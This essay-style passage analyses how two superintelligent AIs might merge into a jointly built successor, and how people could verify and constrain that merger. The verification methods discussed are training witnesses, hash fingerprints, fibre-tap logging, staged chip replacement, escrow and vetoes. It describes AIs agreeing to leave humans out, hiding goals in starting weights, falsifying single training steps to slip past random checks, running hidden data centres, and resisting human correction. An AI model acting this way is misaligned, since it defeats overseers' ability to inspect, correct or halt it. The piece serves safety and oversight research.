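In online discussions in 2009, Dai developed this idea under the name "secure joint construction". It grew out of Tim Freeman's proposal for how an AI could prove its code to another AI, by rebuilding itself from scratch while the other watched and then handing its resources to the rebuilt version. Dai pointed out that two AIs could merge by almost the same method:

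1. They exchange proposals until they agree on a program.
2. They build a machine that runs it, and each monitors the work.
3. Each transfers its resources to the machine and shuts down.

The third step could be dangerous for whichever AI transfers first, so Dai's solution was to program the machine to carry out the joint plan only if both AIs transfer. If only the hardware AI transfers, the machine acts exactly as the hardware AI would have acted, so that AI loses nothing by going first.

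Another participant asked for a version simple enough to test as a short program, and Dai described a game with a trusted construction service. Each player submits a program, the service builds one machine for each different program it receives, and the players decide whether to hand over their resources. The participants worked out that such agreements can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself on its own.

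If people can guarantee themselves almost nothing against two superintelligences, an agreement that leaves them out is as stable as one that includes them. Dai's method was meant to let AIs enforce agreements without courts, and it enforces whatever they agree on. Dai also acknowledged that the discussion assumed the necessary technology, but people would have trouble getting the trusted construction service that the method requires.

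### When the successor is trained

Dai's machine runs a program that both AIs can read. If the AIs train a neural network instead, the training program may be short and readable, but the network's goals depend on what training does to trillions of numbers. Supervisors would have to keep track of:

- the starting weights, meaning the numbers the network begins with
- the training data and its order
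- the training program and its settings
- the computers, to rule out extra training that nobody declared

Testing the finished network can't replace supervising how it is built and installed. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking training done by someone else, points out that a model's final behaviour doesn't establish that the trainer followed the declared process.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to keep the necessary records. At every training step, software on the trainer's computers takes short fingerprints of the data used and of the model before and after the step. It adds them to a signed chain of records, which nobody can later alter without breaking the chain. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded data produces the recorded result. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by at most 19%.

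Full mathematical proofs of training would be stronger but are much slower. Liu and Sharma mention a method that takes up to a second per step for a model with only 10 million parameters. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than ordinary model use because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and carries its state from one step to the next.

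Random checks are good at catching repeated cheating. If the software repeats 1% of the steps, a trainer who falsifies 300 steps has about a 5% chance of escaping. In experiments at this rate, Liu and Sharma detected nearly all tampering on the scale that earlier research had found necessary to corrupt a model with bad data. But a trainer who falsifies a single step escapes 99% of the time, and two superintelligences might need to falsify only one. People could repeat every step, but that would take about as much computing as the training. The software that signs the records also has to resist tampering, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour.

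The starting weights may be a bigger problem. In Liu and Sharma's method, the person checking has a full copy of the model's starting state. If training began from random numbers that people had chosen, the records would cover everything that shaped the merged system. But two merging AIs would probably start from parts of themselves, as Dai later suggested, and those parts could already contain undeclared goals. People would then have to examine an existing AI, which Dai's approach was meant to avoid.

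Even a complete record shows only how the AIs made the system. Anthropic trained Claude, yet its researchers still had to investigate why an early version of one Claude model answered English questions in Russian. A record would let people rule out some kinds of cheating, such as secret extra training just before the handover. It would also help them test the system's goals, because they could repeat parts of the training without the material about human welfare and see whether anything changed.

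People might think of new questions only after the training ends. The survey describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that the training produced those weights. Auditors can later request calculations on the committed material. The AIs would have to make this commitment before they knew what the auditors would ask.

### Matching the running system to the inspected one

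Once people have inspected a finished system and are satisfied with it, they need to know that the AIs install that system and not another. A cryptographic hash can help. This calculation turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one number among trillions in the file gives a completely different string, and with a good hash nobody knows how to construct a second file that gives the same one. People could record the fingerprint when they inspect the system and compare it with the installed system's fingerprint on the day of the handover.

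A matching fingerprint confirms that the installed system is the one that was inspected, but it doesn't show what the system's goals are. If the inspected system gave no weight to human interests, the installed one won't either, and the fingerprints will still match. The fingerprint also has to cover everything that shapes the system's behaviour. Otherwise, the AIs could install the right model weights but add new instructions, a different memory, or a way around a safety filter.

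Someone also has to take the fingerprint on the machines that will run the system. Hardware attestation, the signed chip statement that Duddu and He used for their private inspector, works only if people can trust the chip. According to a survey cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), no single technique for checking chips is good enough against a highly capable adversary. The adversary could tamper with a component's design, alter the silicon or swap a piece of silicon inside the package, and nobody can repair such flaws once the chip is in use.

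Cankaya and colleagues' own design does not need a chip that both sides trust. A device at the edge of a data centre fingerprints all the data that enters or leaves. Passive splitters in the optical fibres copy the light, so the data centre's operator can see exactly what the inspectors receive. The inspectors later pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version within months.

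The device can't detect computers that the operator never declared, so the inspected system could run in every known data centre while a different version runs in a hidden one. In the 2026 story by AI Futures Project, American inspectors search foreign data centres for signs of the dangerous Agent-4. The story assumes they can recognise the model even when it tries to disguise itself, but a note calls this highly uncertain. If the inspectors couldn't recognise it, they would have to check everything the computers were doing.

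### Replacing the old AIs in stages

Two AIs that have agreed on a successor still have to install it, and neither wants to give up its computers first. *AI 2027* suggests that they replace their systems gradually while each monitors the other. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight its rival's entire infrastructure and the 30% of its own that already runs the new AI.

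The table shows how many of every 100 chips would be on each side, assuming all the replaced chips turn against the side that breaks the agreement.

| Share replaced | Two equal rivals: breaker against the rest | One rival has 70 chips and breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 against 50 | 70 against 30 |
| 10% | 45 against 55 | 63 against 37 |
| 30% | 35 against 65 | 49 against 51 |
| 60% | 20 against 80 | 28 against 72 |

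Cheating becomes less attractive with every stage, and the most dangerous time is the beginning, when a much stronger side could still win. The weaker side could reduce this danger by insisting that the stronger one replace its chips first. *AI 2027* also argues that once most of a side's chips run the new AI, that AI will hunt down any computers the side has hidden in secret data centres.

For this to work, the new chips must be unable to run anything except the agreed AI. In the later story by AI Futures Project, the AIs need nearly a year to make enough of them. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing, cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new AI, and hope that undeclared computers make up less than 5% of the total. They then fit servers with tamper-resistant devices that let auditors confirm nobody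 is training AI on them. Then they lift the limits on connections and gradually bring the data centres back online. The story is fiction, but it illustrates that even very intelligent AIs would have to wait for factories to make the chips, and people could use that time to check the merged system.

The staged replacement doesn't protect people who control none of the chips. The new AI opposes whoever breaks the agreement, but if the two AIs agreed to leave people out, neither breaks it by leaving them out. Chips that can run only the merged system would then make the omission permanent. In its commentary on the story, AI Futures Project explains that many leaders accept the new AI because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, and because they are too easily tricked to get reliable commitments from the AIs.

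People would be in a stronger position if they controlled the factories or the electricity. They could release new chips in batches of 10% and require the merged system to pass further checks before each one. They would have to remain able to halt the installation right up to the last batches, which would be hard if the system could use the chips already installed to design weapons or influence elections.

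### Changes after installation

A model can change after people have approved it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse certain requests. A state might therefore have to show that nobody has altered the model since it passed inspection.

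Regular fingerprint checks would reveal any change to a fixed file, but a merged system that keeps learning would change constantly. People could ask the AIs to put the system's objective in a separate component that never changes, and check only that component's fingerprint. This check would still miss a drop in the weight given to human interests if the agreed formula ties that weight to forecasting success, because the formula would stay the same.

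The merged system will also build successors. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which an AI helps build a successor only if the successor keeps the same guarantees, including this rule. They expect this to be extremely difficult, because developers can't yet reliably steer even one generation of AI. If the promise made to people had a 99.9% chance of passing from each generation to the next, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 generations. A superintelligence might go through that many versions quickly. Requiring a proof that each new version keeps the promise would avoid this gradual loss, but only for promises that the AIs can state exactly.

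### Auditors in AI companies and promises between states

Governments face a similar problem when they want to limit AI development in other countries. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, with as many as a hundred listed in a single source. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes measures that would also help with a merger. For example, an operator could hand over its full training record so that a data centre trusted by both sides could repeat parts of the training. Chips could also occasionally save fingerprints of the weights held in their memory. The paper estimated that this kind of logging was one to five years away.

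In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) think governments could start supervising AI companies without new technology. They propose sending American and Chinese inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. AI companies already keep most of these records. To find hidden projects, governments would compare chip makers' sales records with the computers that companies have declared, and look for unexplained electricity use.

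Choussat and Khoja answer the objection that companies would lose their secrets by arguing that states can already steal these secrets easily. They also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's military bases for more than two decades.

Inspectors of this kind could notice early signs of a merger, such as AIs working alone for long periods or an unexplained project that uses a lot of computing power. They could also copy the existing AIs' weights and training records before those AIs controlled the archives. Inspectors would be less useful once construction had begun. Choussat and Khoja expect that people would probably lose the ability to oversee AIs that design ever smarter successors, and they want inspectors to stop companies from reaching that stage. By the time two superintelligences merge, inspectors might see only what the AIs chose to write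 in the logs.

Patell and Guest consider a situation more like the merger itself, in which a party that is about to become far stronger makes a promise to weaker ones. The main difficulty, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a state that has gained overwhelming power.

Gestures of goodwill are weak evidence of good intentions, even when they take a lot of effort or resources. A state that secretly plans to attack has at least as much reason to appear peaceful as one that doesn't, so it will make the same gestures. If two merging AIs cured several diseases before the handover, people would be glad of the cures but would learn little about how much weight the merged system would give to human interests.

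Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state recovers only if it keeps its word, and in measures that make it practically impossible for the state to break its word. One such measure is hardware that prevents AIs from having certain dangerous capabilities, but it may take several more years to develop.

### What people can do about a breach

A check is useful only if people have a way to act on the result, and most remedies work only before the handover or shortly after it. If auditors prove a week after the handover that the merged system gives no weight to human interests, but it already controls the power stations and the armies, people can no longer correct it.

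The simplest remedy is a veto. People who control something the AIs need, such as chip factories, could refuse to supply it until the merged system passes inspection. But the threat is credible only if people could tolerate the consequences of refusing. Suppose an honest merger is worth 100 to people, a dishonest one 0, and a refusal 20, because the AIs might go to war instead of merging. People should accept any merger they think is more than 20% likely to be honest. If they could make a refusal worth 80, the AIs would have to convince them that the chance was above 80%. People can therefore strengthen a veto by preparing for life without the merger, for example by keeping older AIs that they understand and power grids that work without the new ones.

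People could also insist on a trial period, during which the merged system controls only a small share of resources and the old AIs remain available to take over again. A trial might expose honest mistakes, such as a definition of human welfare that leads to absurd decisions. The AIs might welcome it too, since they could be unsure whether they had built what they intended. But a system that intends to betray people can wait for the trial to end. The two AIs might also refuse to keep their old versions available, because each would worry that the other would restart its old version early.

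A third possibility is for people or a neutral party to hold resources that the merged system loses if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest examine this kind of arrangement, called escrow, for states, and identify three difficulties:

- **Timing.** If the holder returns the resources on a fixed date, a cheat can behave well until then.
- **Amount.** The resources have to be worth more than the gains from cheating, and those gains could be vast.
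- **Theft.** A party strong enough to break its promise may be strong enough to take the resources back.

They suggest addressing the first difficulty by placing AI chips in a country that the state making the promise doesn't control. The state could use the chips remotely for as long as it kept its word, so whoever held them would never have to return them. To address the third difficulty, the holder could destroy the chips at the first sign of betrayal.

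A merged system could soon outgrow this arrangement. Suppose people hold 20% of its chips at the handover, and the total number doubles every year. After five years, those chips would be only about 0.6% of the total, and losing them would hardly matter to the system. People would have to demand a share of all new chips as well. Patell and Guest suggest raising the amount over time, or using things that AI can't make more of, such as historical artefacts, but an AI that wants telescopes may not care about artefacts.

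Escrow might work better in the other direction, with people holding back payment to the AI. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes paying an AI for helping to make later AIs safe. Most of the payment would stay in escrow until society was stable and people could judge in hindsight whether the AI had really cooperated. This gives the AI a reason to keep to the deal for years. After a full merger, however, people would no longer control the payment.

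### Correction by people as an obstacle to merging

All these remedies would be easier if people could correct the merged system or switch it off. But Dai warned in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that being correctable may prevent an AI from merging with one that isn't, or that is correctable in a different way.

Suppose people can rewrite the hardware AI's goals but not the telescope AI's. If people can also rewrite the merged system, they could remove telescopes from its objective, so the telescope AI has reason to refuse the merger. If they can't rewrite the merged system, the hardware AI would be helping to build a successor outside their control, which a properly correctable AI shouldn't do.

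Even two correctable AIs could have this problem if they answer to different governments. If either government could correct the merged system alone, each could erase the other's share. If both had to agree, either could block a correction that the other thought urgent.

Dai concluded that safe AIs can stay competitive only if the methods that make them safe also preserve their ability to cooperate with other AIs.

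Locking the objective would reassure both AIs and stop them from quietly deleting the human term later. But it would also stop people from repairing the term, and their first attempt to define human interests would probably contain mistakes. Patell and Guest give a similar warning about guarantees that pass from one AI to the next: developers may need to change an AI's goals to prevent accidents, and the same method could lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones.

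The conflict may not be absolute, because the telescope AI also gains from merging. Suppose it expects 30% of all resources if it stays out and 39% if it merges, but fears that people might use their power of correction to remove the telescope term entirely. It should still merge if it thinks the chance of this is below about 23%, since 39% × 0.77 is about 30%. People could reduce this risk by accepting a narrower power, such as the right to pause the merged system or to revise only the definition of human interests. But they then couldn't remove a different term that turned out to cancel their own.
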